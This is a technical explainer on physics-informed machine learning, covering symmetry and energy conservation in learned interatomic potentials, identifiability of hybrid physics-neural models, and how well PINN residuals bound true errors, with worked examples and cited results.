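Some unconstrained networks do better than networks with a symmetry built in, even when the symmetry is exact and building it in should not, in principle, reduce accuracy. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, does not use the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. One proposed explanation is that the constraint blocks some paths through weight space, so training gets stuck at points that an unconstrained network could leave.

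Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues relax the constraint during training. Each layer computes

β × (equivariant part) + α × (unconstrained part),

and the method adjusts α and β as training goes on. If the data are fully symmetric, α provably tends to zero under the method's assumptions, so the finished layer is equivariant. On the classification of randomly rotated 3D shapes, this raised the accuracy of an equivariant network from 68% to 80%. The final network obeys the same constraint in theory, which suggests that the route taken in training made the difference. On shapes that all stood the same way up, accuracy rose from 68% to 90%, but there the orientation itself is useful and the relaxed network can exploit it.

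### What a symmetry score of zero means

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, put 64 trained potentials through 14 tests. Each test checks a property that any true potential must have, so it needs no quantum-mechanical calculation for comparison. For rotations, they turn a 13-atom cluster in eight random ways, record the average changes in energy and in the turned-back forces, and compute

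score = exp[−(energy change / 1 meV + force change / 1 meV/Å)].

A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV. An ångström (Å) is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the size of an atom.

Potentials with rotational symmetry built in, including MACE, GRACE and NequIP, score above 0.98, while PET, ORB and AllScAIP, which have to learn it, score 0.000. The scale is very strict, so a score of 0.000 does not necessarily mean total failure. Changes of 0.5 meV in energy and 0.5 meV/Å in force give a score of 0.37, and changes of 5 meV and 5 meV/Å give 0.00005. MatterSim's two versions use inputs that do not change under rotation, yet they score only 0.90 and 0.82, which correspond to combined changes of 0.1 and 0.2, probably from rounding.

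The overall scores give a little more information about the size of the errors. A potential's overall score is the 14th root of the product of its test scores. PET-OAM-XL, one version of PET, scores 0.11 overall but would score 0.77 with a perfect rotation score. Its rotation score must therefore be about 10⁻¹², which means the combined change in energy and force is at least 24 for each of the ten elements tested. A change of 12 meV in energy, or about 1 meV per atom, plus 12 meV/Å in force would reach 24. For comparison, the most accurate specialised model in the same study has a force error of 55 meV/Å.

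So a model that scores zero can have a symmetry error well below its ordinary error, as Domina and colleagues found for their own PET model. It can also have a much larger symmetry error, because the score cannot fall below zero. To tell which, one has to compare the change in meV with the model's total error. Isolated clusters are also unlike the crystals PET-OAM-XL was trained on, so its symmetry may be better on familiar structures.

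The test for mirror symmetry is just as strict. DPA-4-Pro scores 0.99 on rotations and 0.04 on reflections, but a mismatch of just 0.3% in the predicted stress is enough to produce a score of 0.04. Even an error this small can slowly skew a simulated crystal whose shape is free to change. Averaging the stress over the structure and its inverted image removes the error but doubles the computation.

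### Forces from an energy, or forces predicted directly

As in a Hamiltonian network, a potential can output a single energy and obtain the forces by automatic differentiation. The work done by these forces depends only on where the atoms start and finish, so the total energy stays constant apart from errors due to the finite time step. A potential can also output the forces directly, which makes each step faster because it skips the differentiation, but these forces may not be the gradient of any energy function.

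A small example shows the consequences. A ball of mass 1 moves in a plane, and a spring pulls it towards the centre with force (−x, −y). Suppose a model predicts

F = (−x − cy, −y + cx), with c = 0.01.

The force is wrong by 1%, and the error always points sideways. When the ball circles anticlockwise at radius a, the error pushes it forwards all the way round and adds 2πca² of energy per turn, where c = 0.01. The ball's total energy is a², so this energy grows by about 6% per turn and more than 500-fold over 100 turns.

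The faulty force is perfectly equivariant under rotations of the plane, so rotational symmetry does not guarantee energy conservation. A potential can also conserve energy without being rotationally symmetric. If it derives its forces from an energy that depends slightly on orientation, it conserves that energy but can set an isolated molecule spinning.

Hänseroth and Dreßler test the forces in two main ways. First, they stretch a bond and compare the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy. This checks that the two outputs agree, but a directly predicted force could fail it and still be the exact slope of some other energy. The second test, *reciprocity*, checks whether the force comes from any energy at all. They move one coordinate and record the change in the force along another, then swap the two coordinates and repeat. If the force comes from an energy, the two changes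 are equal. In the example, they are −c and c, so the force doesn't come from any energy.

| Potential | Forces | Rotation | Agreement with energy | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (large) | from energy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| eSEN-sm | from energy | 0.922 | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| eSEN-sm | direct | 0.932 | 0.006 | 0.086 |
| PET-OAM-XL | from energy | 0.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| ORB-v3 | from energy | 0.000 | 0.823 | 0.423 |
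| ORB-v3 | direct | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.129 |

On the scale for agreement with energy, 0.208 means a mismatch of roughly 80 meV/Å and 0.006 means about 250 meV/Å. The version of ORB-v3 that derives its forces from an energy should score 1 on both tests. Its shortfall must come from numerical effects, such as single precision and the coarse steps that single precision requires, or from roughness in the energy itself. The gap between the two ORB versions therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the choice of forces, and the eSEN pair is a better comparison.

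Hänseroth and Dreßler cite several studies in which the total energy drifted steadily in long simulations with direct forces, including those of ORB-v2 and ORB-v3. A thermostat, which adds or removes heat to hold the temperature, can hide the drift, but the atoms may still spend the wrong share of time in each arrangement. The direct models had the four lowest scores on a test of these shares. Running a simulation backwards does not reveal the problem, because the usual solver retraces its path under any force that depends only on position.

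Deriving forces from an energy does not guarantee a stable simulation either. One version of ORB-v3 drifts because it limits how many neighbours each atom can have, so its energy jumps when a neighbour drops off the list. Hänseroth and Dreßler also retrained a MACE potential in three ways on 572 calculations for molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. Leaving all the weights free gave the lowest force error, and the resulting model still passed the tests of rotation, reflection and agreement with energy. But when it was used to simulate a crystal of pure sulfur at a set temperature of 300 kelvin, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. The other two retrained models completed all 10,000 steps. In this single case, the built-in properties did not prevent errors in the parts of the energy function that the new data did not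 constrain.

### When to build in and when to learn

Rotational symmetry and energy conservation can be built in separately. PET, for example, learns the symmetry but builds in conservation by deriving forces from an energy. This is reasonable because rotating a training example gives another correct one with almost no computation, and averaging predictions over rotations can reduce the remaining error. No similar method produces examples of energy conservation. Training on correct forces makes the errors smaller, but they can still consistently add or remove energy over repeated cycles.

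Deriving the forces from an energy is the safer default for long simulations at constant energy and for vibration frequencies, which depend on how the forces change with position. Directly predicted forces make sense for screening many structures, where speed matters and errors have no time to build up. They can also work in longer simulations that regularly correct them with forces derived from an energy.

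Building in rotational symmetry is most useful when data are scarce, when the training set cannot cover the orientations met in use, or when a later calculation relies on a quantity being exactly zero. A target of high angular order also favours building it in, or at least using suitable input features. Learning the symmetry is reasonable when data are plentiful, the target is low-order, such as energy or force, and speed matters, as long as the measured equivariance error is small compared with the total error.

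Before imposing a symmetry, modelers have to check that it holds for the model's inputs. For example, rotating a molecule on a metal surface changes the energy if the surface stays fixed, so a model given only the molecule should not be invariant to rotation. If the inputs also include the surface, the model can be invariant, because rotating both together leaves the energy unchanged.

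## Joining a known physics model to a network without letting the network take over

Engineers and hydrologists often have a working equation that leaves out one effect or contains coefficients nobody has measured. A hybrid model keeps the equation and trains a network to supply the missing effect or coefficients. But a flexible network can also learn the part that the equation already covers.

### Three ways to divide the work

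Take a pendulum with friction of an unknown form. Let v be the angular velocity and k the ratio g/ℓ. A network can join the equation in three places:

- It can add a correction to the known dynamics, dv/dt = −k sin θ + f(θ, v). Here f depends on the whole state, so it can represent any effect the equation lacks.
- It can supply a parameter, dv/dt = −k(θ, v) sin θ. The equation keeps its form, but the coefficient can change during the swing.
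- It can replace a single term, dv/dt = −k sin θ − f(v). Here f stands for friction alone and depends only on the velocity.

Hydrologists often let a network supply the parameters. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) describes one such model in two lines:

parameters = LSTM(weather, basin attributes)
river flow = HBV(parameters, weather).

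HBV is a traditional rainfall-runoff model. The team rewrote HBV's equations so that software can differentiate through them, which lets the LSTM train on errors in the predicted flow.

The model's form affects whether data can determine k. If friction depends only on velocity, it is the same at any two moments with the same velocity, so the accelerations differ by −k(sin θ₁ − sin θ₂), which gives k. But if f can also depend on the angle, it can contain any multiple of sin θ, so any value of k can fit the data. A coefficient that changes during the swing is almost as flexible. If it equals g/ℓ + cv/sin θ, it reproduces a friction force −cv everywhere except at the bottom of the swing, where sin θ is zero.

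### Perfect predictions from a meaningless parameter

An even simpler system shows the problem in full. Write x′ for dx/dt and take the hybrid model

x′ = −px + f(x),

where p is an unknown decay rate and f is a network. Suppose the true law is x′ = −2x. Every value of p then fits perfectly, with f(x) = (p − 2)x. With p = 5, the physics component decays much too fast and the network adds 3x to compensate. With p = −1, the physics component grows and the network supplies all the decay. The predictions are exact in both cases, from every starting point, so more recordings would not help.

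In *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) prove more generally that an added unknown function is not identifiable if a known term depends only on the function's inputs and has an unknown parameter that appears nowhere else. They point out that in cases like the one above, the hybrid form contributes no physical knowledge. Fitting it is equivalent to fitting a neural ODE, because the data determine only the sum of the two parts.

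A parameter that appears in two places can make the problem solvable. In one of their examples, two substances u and w activate each other and decay at the same unknown rate d:

u′ = f(w) − du
w′ = u − dw.

Suppose we can measure only w. The second equation gives u = w′ + dw, and substituting this into the first gives

w″ + 2dw′ + d²w − f(w) = 0.

The function f does not depend on w′, so it cannot imitate the term 2dw′. The data therefore determine d, and then f. If the substances decayed at different rates, the calculation would give only the sum of the rates, and f could absorb the rest. Measuring u as well would separate the rates. This kind of analysis can guide the choice of sensors before training, though it assumes unlimited, noise-free data.

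The unknown part can also be the link between the system and the measurements. If x′ = −2x and z′ = −z, a sensor that reads x gives the same readings as one that reads z². The decay rate could therefore be any positive number if a network represents the sensor. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, work out when such a link is identifiable.

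### Choosing the smallest correction

One remedy is to penalize the size of f, so that the fit uses the smallest f that matches the data. When the truth is −2x, the correction (p − 2)x is zero at p = 2, so the penalty selects the correct value of p.

Now suppose the truth is −2x + 0.5x³ and the recorded values of x are spread uniformly between −1 and 1. A perfect fit requires f(x) = (p − 2)x + 0.5x³, whose average square is

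(p − 2)²/3 + (p − 2)/5 + 1/28.

The penalty is smallest when 2(p − 2)/3 + 1/5 = 0, which gives p = 1.7. The correction is then −0.3x + 0.5x³. The predictions are still exact, but the decay rate is 15% too low. Over this range, a straight line can approximate part of the cubic term, and minimizing the penalty shifts that part into the physics model. Fitting −px to the true rates of change by least squares, with no network, would also give p = 1.7.

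The fitted decay rate p also depends on the range of the data, which a real decay rate would not. For values between −a and a, the penalty gives p = 2 − 0.3a², which is 1.925 for a = ½ and 0.8 for a = 2.

Knowing more about the missing effect can solve this. If we know from theory that the effect has no linear part near zero, we can write f(x) = x²g(x), where g is a smooth network. The slope of the whole law at x = 0 is then −p, so data near zero give p = 2.

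### APHYNITY

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, turned the smallest-correction rule into a method called APHYNITY. It looks for a physics component F_p and a network F_a that

minimise ‖F_a‖, subject to F_p + F_a reproducing every recorded trajectory.

The split is provably unique if every possible law has exactly one nearest neighbour among the laws that the physics component can express. The example above meets this condition, so p can be wrong even when the split is unique.

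During training, a solver runs the combined equation from each recorded starting state. The loss is ‖F_a‖ plus λ times the trajectory error, and λ keeps rising while any error remains. Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems, where they knew the true parameters:

| System | Missing from the physics | Parameter error, physics alone | Parameter error, APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | friction | 13.2% | 4.0% |
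| Waves | damping | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Reaction and diffusion | reaction | 67.6% | 2.3% |

In the x³ example, adding the network did not change p. With the pendulum, it helped because the team fitted whole trajectories. Fitting an incomplete equation to a trajectory distorts its parameters, because they are adjusted to offset errors that build up over time. The combined model can follow the trajectory without this distortion. The pendulum is also a favourable case because friction, which depends on dθ/dt, barely resembles the known term, which depends on sin θ. The product of sin θ and dθ/dt is the rate of change of −cos θ, so its average over many swings is close to zero.

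The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. On the reaction-diffusion system, training the two components together without the penalty gave a parameter error of 6.4%. Nothing in that loss favoured the correct parameter values, so the result probably reflects the starting values and the network's inductive bias.

Yin and colleagues suggest using the size of the correction to judge how much physics is missing. For the pendulum, the squared size was 132 with the frictionless equation, 8.5 with the full equation, and 623 with a general Hamiltonian network as the physics component. Such a network can represent the frictionless pendulum, so it should never need a larger correction than the frictionless equation. Training evidently did not find the smallest correction for the network, so the size is a rough guide at best.

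### Physics-integrated autoencoders

APHYNITY was designed for recordings that share one set of parameters. *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) deals with pendulums, each with its own frequency, friction and driving force. An *autoencoder* compresses each recording to a few numbers and reconstructs the recording from them. A *variational* autoencoder produces a probability distribution for these numbers instead of single values. Takeishi and Kalousis made one of the numbers the frequency ω = √(g/ℓ) in the frictionless equation and fed the others to networks that supply the effects missing from that equation.

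The loss includes two kinds of safeguard. One penalises the difference between the full model's output and its output with the networks switched off. The other uses the physics component to generate swings with a known ω and trains the encoder to recover that value. Because real swings include friction and driving, the encoder also learns to convert each recording into its frictionless, undriven counterpart before estimating ω.

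| Model | Reconstruction error | Error in ω |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Physics and networks, no safeguards | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Physics and networks, with safeguards | 0.363 | 0.229 |

The two hybrids reconstructed the recordings about equally well, although one had more than four times the other's error in ω, so the reconstructions alone would not have revealed the problem. The hybrid with safeguards recovered ω no better than the physics alone, so the safeguards kept the networks from making the estimate worse but did not improve it. The most important safeguard was the comparison with the switched-off networks, without which the error in ω rose to 0.889.

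### Penalising only the overlap

A penalty on the size of the correction also discourages the network from learning effects that the physics lacks. *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (Kon, de Vos and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower penalty in a model that predicts the motor voltage needed to move an X-ray machine along a planned path. The physical part of the model covers inertia, damping and gravity, and a network covers cable forces and complicated friction. The loss penalises only the part of the network's output that some combination of the physical terms could have produced, which is computed by *orthogonal projection* at the recorded data points.

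The penalty reduced the typical voltage error from 0.046 V to 0.038 V. It reduced the network's contribution much more, from 1.410 V to 0.325 V. The physical model alone had an error of 0.321 V, so the penalised network contributed about as much as was needed to correct it. On a new path, the hybrid cut the average tracking error from 0.095 to 0.020 degrees, though the largest error barely changed.

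This penalty does not fix the x³ example. If f has no overlap with x, the average of x f(x) is zero, so (p − 2)/3 + 1/10 = 0 and p is again 1.7.

The narrower penalty is more useful when the equation itself has to be learned. In *sparse discovery*, a modeller starts with a library of candidate terms, such as θ, θ² and sin θ, and penalises the absolute size of their coefficients so that most become zero. This also shrinks the coefficients that should stay, and a network can then fit what those terms miss. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) proves that a size penalty on the network does not prevent this.

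For a small version of their argument, take one library term with a true coefficient of 1 and an average square of 1. Let w be its coefficient in the equation and g the amount of the same term in the network's output. Minimising

(1 − w − g)² + 0.1g² + 0.05|w|

gives w = 0.725 and g = 0.25. The total is 0.975, so the prediction is off by 2.5% but the coefficient by 27.5%. A much heavier penalty on g would give w ≈ 0.975 and the same total. With an ordinary size penalty, that would also suppress everything else the network should learn. OrthoReg penalises only the overlap with the library, so it can use a heavy penalty without this cost.

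Richter and Kilbertus tested OrthoReg on a damped pendulum with three extra forces missing from the library. They scored each method's choice of terms from 0 to 1, where 1 means exactly the right terms. OrthoReg scored 0.93, a hybrid with a size penalty scored 0.61, and sparse discovery without a network scored 0.43. But on familiar data, OrthoReg's trajectory error was about 12 times that of the hybrid with the size penalty.

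The ratios make OrthoReg's results on unfamiliar data look better than they are. Richter and Kilbertus divide each error by the size of the signal, so a model that always predicts zero scores 1. When the pendulum's parameters changed, OrthoReg's error in the rates of change was between 2 and 2.5, while the size penalty's was 790 in one table and 218 in another. OrthoReg avoided enormous errors, but it was still less accurate than always predicting zero. On a milder test with the original parameters, the predicted trajectories of all three methods scored about 1.

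Its advantage in choosing terms also depends on clean data. The advantage nearly vanished with irregular sampling (0.31 against 0.30) and disappeared with heavy measurement noise, partly because the team computed the rates of change from the noisy measurements.

### When the missing physics varies between systems

In an autoencoder with a physics component, the numbers that feed the network have no fixed meaning. For example, rotating a pair of independent, normally distributed numbers leaves their distribution unchanged, and the network can learn to undo the rotation. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024) remove much of this freedom by giving the model several recordings from the same system and making the distribution of the network's numbers depend on them.

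They prove that this determines the numbers up to a linear transformation if the systems are varied enough and certain other conditions hold. If the network has d unknown numbers and each distribution has e adjustable statistics, training needs at least de + 1 different systems. Their pendulum has three unknowns (friction, and the strength and frequency of the driving force), and a normal distribution has two statistics (mean and variance), so the minimum is seven. In the experiment, the correlation with the true values passed 0.85 at seven systems and levelled off from eight.

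Their method reconstructed the pendulum recordings about as well as the 2021 autoencoder, with a mean squared error of 0.029 compared with 0.027. When both models predicted a new recording of the same system from a different starting angle, their method's error was 0.069 and the autoencoder's was 1.74, a 25-fold difference that the reconstruction errors had not shown. On videos of a real double pendulum, the older methods' errors were two to three orders of magnitude larger for prediction than for reconstruction, while the new method's errors were about the same for both.

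The guarantee is weaker than "identifiable" may suggest. When Ye and colleagues compared individual learned numbers with the true parameters, without allowing a linear transformation, the correlation was only 0.55 for the driven pendulum. The method also requires knowing which recordings belong together. Even data from a thousand systems would not resolve the ambiguity in x′ = −px + f(x), because adding 1 to p in every system and x to f leaves every trajectory unchanged. Only a prior assumption about the likely values of p can resolve it.

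### Checks on a finished hybrid

A builder can start by switching off each component in turn. With p = 5 and f = 3x, switching off the network leaves a decay that is much too fast, and switching off the physics leaves exponential growth. If the two parts are large and mostly cancel, the split between them is probably arbitrary. The X-ray experiment suggests that the network's typical output should be about as large as the error of the best physics-only fit.

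Comparing the hybrid with a network trained on the same data without any physics component shows whether the physics improves the predictions. In river forecasting, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) found in *To bucket or not to bucket?* that models in which an LSTM supplies changing parameters to a traditional model could not outperform purely data-driven ones. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* reports that hybrids and LSTMs also perform similarly on extreme events. By contrast, Shi, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Learning Meets Process-Based Models* that hybrids predicted crop biomass better than either deep learning or process-based models alone.

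The next check is to refit the model from several random starting points and compare the parameters. If p comes out as 1, 4 and 7 and the predictions are equally good, the data do not determine p. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a penalty can lead every run to the same wrong value. When Ye and colleagues retrained the 2021 autoencoder on the driven pendulum, the numbers fed to its network had a correlation of 0.80 between runs but only 0.29 with the true parameters.

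Refitting on a different range of data is a harder test. In the x³ example, halving the range would move p from 1.7 to 1.925. Another test is to fix p at several values, retrain the network without the penalty each time, and see whether the error changes. If it does not, the penalty alone determines p.

When a network supplies a physics model's changing parameters, plotting them against the model's state can reveal a wrong equation. Suppose a basin storing S mm of water releases 0.001S² mm per day, but the model assumes it releases kS, with k constant. A network can fit the flow perfectly by setting k = 0.001S, so k doubles whenever the storage doubles.

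The most direct check is to compare the model's internal variables with measurements not used in training, such as snow depth or soil moisture for a model trained on river flow. *To bucket or not to bucket?* reports that its hybrids could recover such variables and calls this their remaining advantage over data-driven models. This kind of comparison also showed that the mass-conserving network was discarding winter snow.

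If no such measurements exist, one can infer the parameters from one recording and use them to predict another from the same system, as Ye and colleagues did. This test can detect a correction that works only for the recording it was fitted to, but not an exact trade-off such as p = 5 with f = 3x, which predicts every recording correctly.

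## Checking a trained model against the equation it was given

Anyone can compute the residual of a trained PINN without knowing the true solution, so studies often report it as evidence of quality. Users care about the error, the difference between the network's output and the true solution. How closely the residual and the error are linked depends on the equation.

### Small residuals with large errors

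In an earlier example, (1 − t)² had zero residual at both collocation points but was wrong between them. Adding more points helps, but no finite number guarantees accuracy between them. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, prove that adding a smooth bump to the output can always change its value at some other point by any amount without changing the loss. A given network may be unable to form such a bump, so the proof does not show that these errors are common.

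An error can also be large when the residual is tiny everywhere. Take a string with both ends fixed and shake it very slightly below its lowest natural frequency. Its steady shape u(x) obeys

−u″ − (π² − δ)u = f, with u(0) = u(1) = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

If the force f is chosen so that the true solution is sin 2πx, adding sin πx to that solution changes the left-hand side by only δ sin πx, because the equation is so close to resonance. The prediction sin 2πx + sin πx therefore has an error as large as the solution itself, but its residual is less than a billionth of f. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* and point out that the problem has exactly one solution.

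A prediction with a large residual can also be more accurate than one with a small residual. Wang and colleagues trained a network on solved diffusion problems and tested it on harder ones. Its error was 17% of the size of the solution, while a prediction of zero everywhere has an error of 100%. Yet the network's residual was 7.4 times that of the zero prediction, because the second derivatives in the equation magnify small ripples in the network's output.

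### From a residual to an error bound

For a linear equation Lu = f, let the error d be the prediction minus the true solution, and let r be the residual. Then Ld = r, so the error satisfies the original equation with the residual in place of f. A *stability estimate* is a proof that ‖d‖ ≤ C‖r‖ for some known number C. For the string, the smallest possible C is 1/δ, or 100 million.

For laws that evolve in time, the growth of the error is easy to follow. Suppose the true law is x′ = ax and the prediction starts at the right value. The error then obeys d′ = ad + r, and if the residual never exceeds ε in size,

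|d(t)| ≤ ε(e^(at) − 1)/a.

With ε = 0.01 and t = 10, the bound is 0.01 for a = −1 and 220 for a = 1, because earlier errors shrink over time when a is negative and grow when a is positive.

Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, prove a similar bound for systems with several variables. They replace a with the fastest rate at which two states can move apart. Older bounds used the Lipschitz constant, which also counts rotation, even though states that circle together do not separate. In one example with both growth and rotation, the final error was 0.039, the new bound was 0.060 and the older bound was 22.7. For an unstable oscillator, the error was 0.0006, the new bound was 0.023 and the older bound was 57 million.

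The choice of units can matter just as much. For small swings of a one-metre pendulum, θ″ = −9.81θ. If error is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared angle and velocity errors, in radians and seconds, states can separate at a rate of 4.4 per second. A residual of at most 0.01 gives an error bound of over 50 billion after seven seconds. Dividing the velocity by √9.81 before measuring the error reduces the separation rate to zero and the bound for the same prediction to 0.022 radians.

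For partial differential equations, the bound must also include errors in the initial and boundary conditions. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derived an early version of such a bound and applied it to four equations, including the heat and Navier–Stokes equations. It needed constants that are hard to compute outside textbook cases. In *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025), they therefore estimate the constants on successively finer meshes and apply the method to slow viscous flow around a cylinder. They acknowledge that merely guessing the constants' limits from the trend gives an indicator of the error, not a rigorous bound.

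Small mistakes in the constants matter too. For a heated rod, Hillebrecht and Unger multiply the Euclidean norm of the errors at the two ends by 2/3 to get an error inside the rod. If both ends are off by 1, the formula they use to extend the end errors gives an error of 1 all along the rod. The norm of the end errors is √2, and two-thirds of that is only 0.94, so the factor should be at least 1/√2, or about 0.71.

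### What certified bounds cover so far

A rigorous bound needs a limit on the residual everywhere, including between sample points. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, compute one with verification software. For the partial differential equations, this software takes a small region of inputs and works out a range that is certain to contain the residual. Multiplying the largest possible residual by a stability constant, and allowing for boundary and initial errors, gives the bound:

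| Equation | Certified bound | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Wave, one dimension | 0.00047 | 0.00025 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Elasticity, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Allen–Cahn, one dimension | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffest case | 0.23 | 0.0012 |

The first four bounds are tight, within about twice the measured error. The bound for the oscillator, an ordinary differential equation, is about 190 times too large. A solution with a tight bound can still be inaccurate. The Poisson solution peaks at about 0.05, so its certified error is 8% of the peak. Certifying each of the first four networks took about 35 to 85 minutes, even though the problems have at most two space dimensions and most of the networks are simple ones in which training adjusts only the last layer.

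Anwer and colleagues can certify the value at a chosen point, but only after converting the network's output into values on a mesh. For a linear equation, computing the full correction on that mesh gives the standard finite-element solution. They therefore claim no advantage for a single problem. Their method is meant for networks that propose solutions to many related problems, where an approximate correction may be enough.

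A nonlinear equation can have several solutions, so a zero residual does not show which one the network has found. For example, u(1 − u) = 0 holds for both u = 0 and u = 1. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) proves that residual and error are equivalent near a chosen family of solutions, under certain stability assumptions. To use this result, one must already know that the network is close enough to that family. *StablePDENet* (2026) proves another local bound but notes that its assumptions are not checked after training, so the theorem does not certify the trained model.

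### When the worse model has the lower residual

Without a certificate, people often rank PINNs by residual. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (Musah, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when a problem involves two fields linked by an identity.

Take −u″ = 1 with u = 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1. The solution is x(1 − x)/2. To avoid second derivatives, modellers often introduce the slope q as a separate field and write

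−q′ = 1, with q = u′.

Computing q from u builds the identity q = u′ into the model. Alternatively, the network can output both u and q, with a penalty on the difference between q and u′.

Suppose the model with the built-in identity learns u = x(1 − x)/2 + 0.01 sin πx, which is off by 8% at the peak. Its mean squared residual is 0.0049. The penalised model can instead output u = 0 and q = ½ − x. Its u is completely wrong, but its residual is zero because −q′ = 1 exactly. The mean squared difference between q and u′ is 0.083, which adds only 0.00008 to the loss at a penalty weight of 0.001. The penalised model therefore has a lower residual and a lower total loss than the first model, even though its solution is much less accurate.

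The general reason, according to Musah, is that the penalised model can represent every function the built-in model can and many more, so its lowest possible residual can't be higher than the built-in model's. Training may not find that minimum, so the penalised model does not always reach the lower residual.

Musah measured how often this happens by training matched pairs of models that differed only in whether the identity was imposed through a penalty or built in. A pair counted as inverted if the penalised model had the lower residual but failed the checks described below, while the built-in model passed them. Of 64 pairs, 53 were inverted: 23 of 32 on a two-dimensional version of the equation above, and 30 of 32 on Burgers' equation, a simple model of viscous flow. In a test across six architectures, all on Burgers' equation, 46 of 48 pairs were inverted. The built-in model's residual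 was typically 20 to 34 times higher in the inverted pairs.

All these pairs used a penalty weight of 0.001, so the rates apply only to weak penalties. Musah tried a weight of 1 once, on a third problem, and the penalised model's residual was 18 times higher than the built-in model's. Ranking by residual would have rejected the penalised model. The scoring also depends on whether a model breaks the identity, not on how far it is from the true solution.

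One remedy is to substitute a single field into the original equation. In the example, u = 0 gives −u″ − 1 = −1 rather than 0, which shows that the model fails the equation. This check requires the higher derivatives that the second field was meant to avoid, but they are computed only once, after training.

### Musah's checks and the source-deletion test

The third problem is a steady flow in a disc, driven by a ring-shaped source of *vorticity* ω, the local spin of the fluid. The stream function ψ gives the velocity, and the identity is ω = −∇²ψ. A model must pass four checks on points not used in training before Musah compares its residual with others:

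- The mean squared violation of the identity is at most 10⁻⁶.
- The mean square of ψ on the rim, where it should be zero, is at most 10⁻⁶.
- The flow moves vorticity around without creating any. The gains and losses from this movement must therefore cancel over the whole disc, to within 5% of their average size.
- The *enstrophy*, a measure of the total squared vorticity, is at least 10⁻⁴, which rules out a motionless fluid.

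| Model | Residual | Identity violation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity penalised, weight 0.001 | 0.00601 | 3.3 | rejected |
| Identity built in | 0.00609 | 0 | accepted |
| Built in, with template, source removed | 0.00635 | 0 | accepted |
| Built in, with template | 0.0868 | 0 | accepted |
| Identity penalised, weight 1 | 0.112 | 0.0071 | rejected |

Musah's table puts the residuals of the first two models 1.3% apart, but the text gives a margin of 9.37%. Both margins are small for a single pair of runs, so the matched pairs are much better evidence.

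The two models with a "template" test a different problem. Modellers sometimes steer a network towards a structure they expect, and here the template pulled the vorticity towards four chosen spots. With the source present, the enstrophy was 0.601. Musah then removed the source, kept everything else and ran the model again. The enstrophy was 0.569, so about 95% of the structure remained without its supposed cause. (The abstract says 97%, and a later passage gives 0.249 for the enstrophy without the source. The table does not include enstrophy, so the 95% comes from the two values reported with the experiment.)

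Both versions passed all four checks. Musah concludes that no measurement on a single run can separate structure due to physics from structure due to a template. In this case, though, the residual did indicate a problem. The formula for the source implies that a motionless fluid would have a mean squared residual of about 0.18, so the model with the template, at 0.087, was still far from solving the equation. It would have failed a check that limited the residual relative to that of a motionless fluid. The deletion test is more valuable when a template fits the equation well.

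The four checks also don't reveal that the problem, as Musah writes it, has more than one solution. The only boundary condition is ψ = 0 on the rim, so one can add a rigid rotation, with ω = c and ψ = c(1 − r²)/4, to any circular flow that solves the problem. The result has zero residual and satisfies the identity, the boundary condition and the vorticity balance for every c. The numerical reference solution avoids this ambiguity by setting the vorticity to zero outside the disc. A network given only the written conditions could pass every check and still predict a flow that rotates at the wrong speed.

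### An accurate solution of the wrong equation

Someone may also type the wrong viscosity into a configuration file. The network then learns to solve the wrong equation, but its residual is still small because the software computes it with the same wrong number. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, recover the coefficient from the trained network without retraining it or using data.

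Burgers' equation is ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x², where ν is the viscosity. At each of many points, compute A = ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x and B = ∂²u/∂x² from the network's output. The residual is A − νB. Treat A and B as lists of numbers, and write AᵀB for the sum of the products of matching entries. The total squared residual is

‖A − νB‖² = AᵀA − 2νAᵀB + ν²BᵀB.

Setting its derivative with respect to ν to zero gives the coefficient that best fits the network:

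ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB.

The *normalised residual* is the part of A that this best coefficient leaves unexplained:

ρ = ‖A − ν̂B‖² / ‖A‖².

For example, let A = (2.1, 3.9, 6.0) and B = (1, 2, 3). Then AᵀB = 27.9 and BᵀB = 14, so ν̂ ≈ 1.993. The difference A − ν̂B is about (0.107, −0.086, 0.021), and its squared entries sum to about 0.0193. Dividing by AᵀA = 55.62 gives ρ ≈ 0.00035. The network therefore closely satisfies an equation of this form with a coefficient near 2. If its documentation gives the coefficient as 3, there is an error somewhere.

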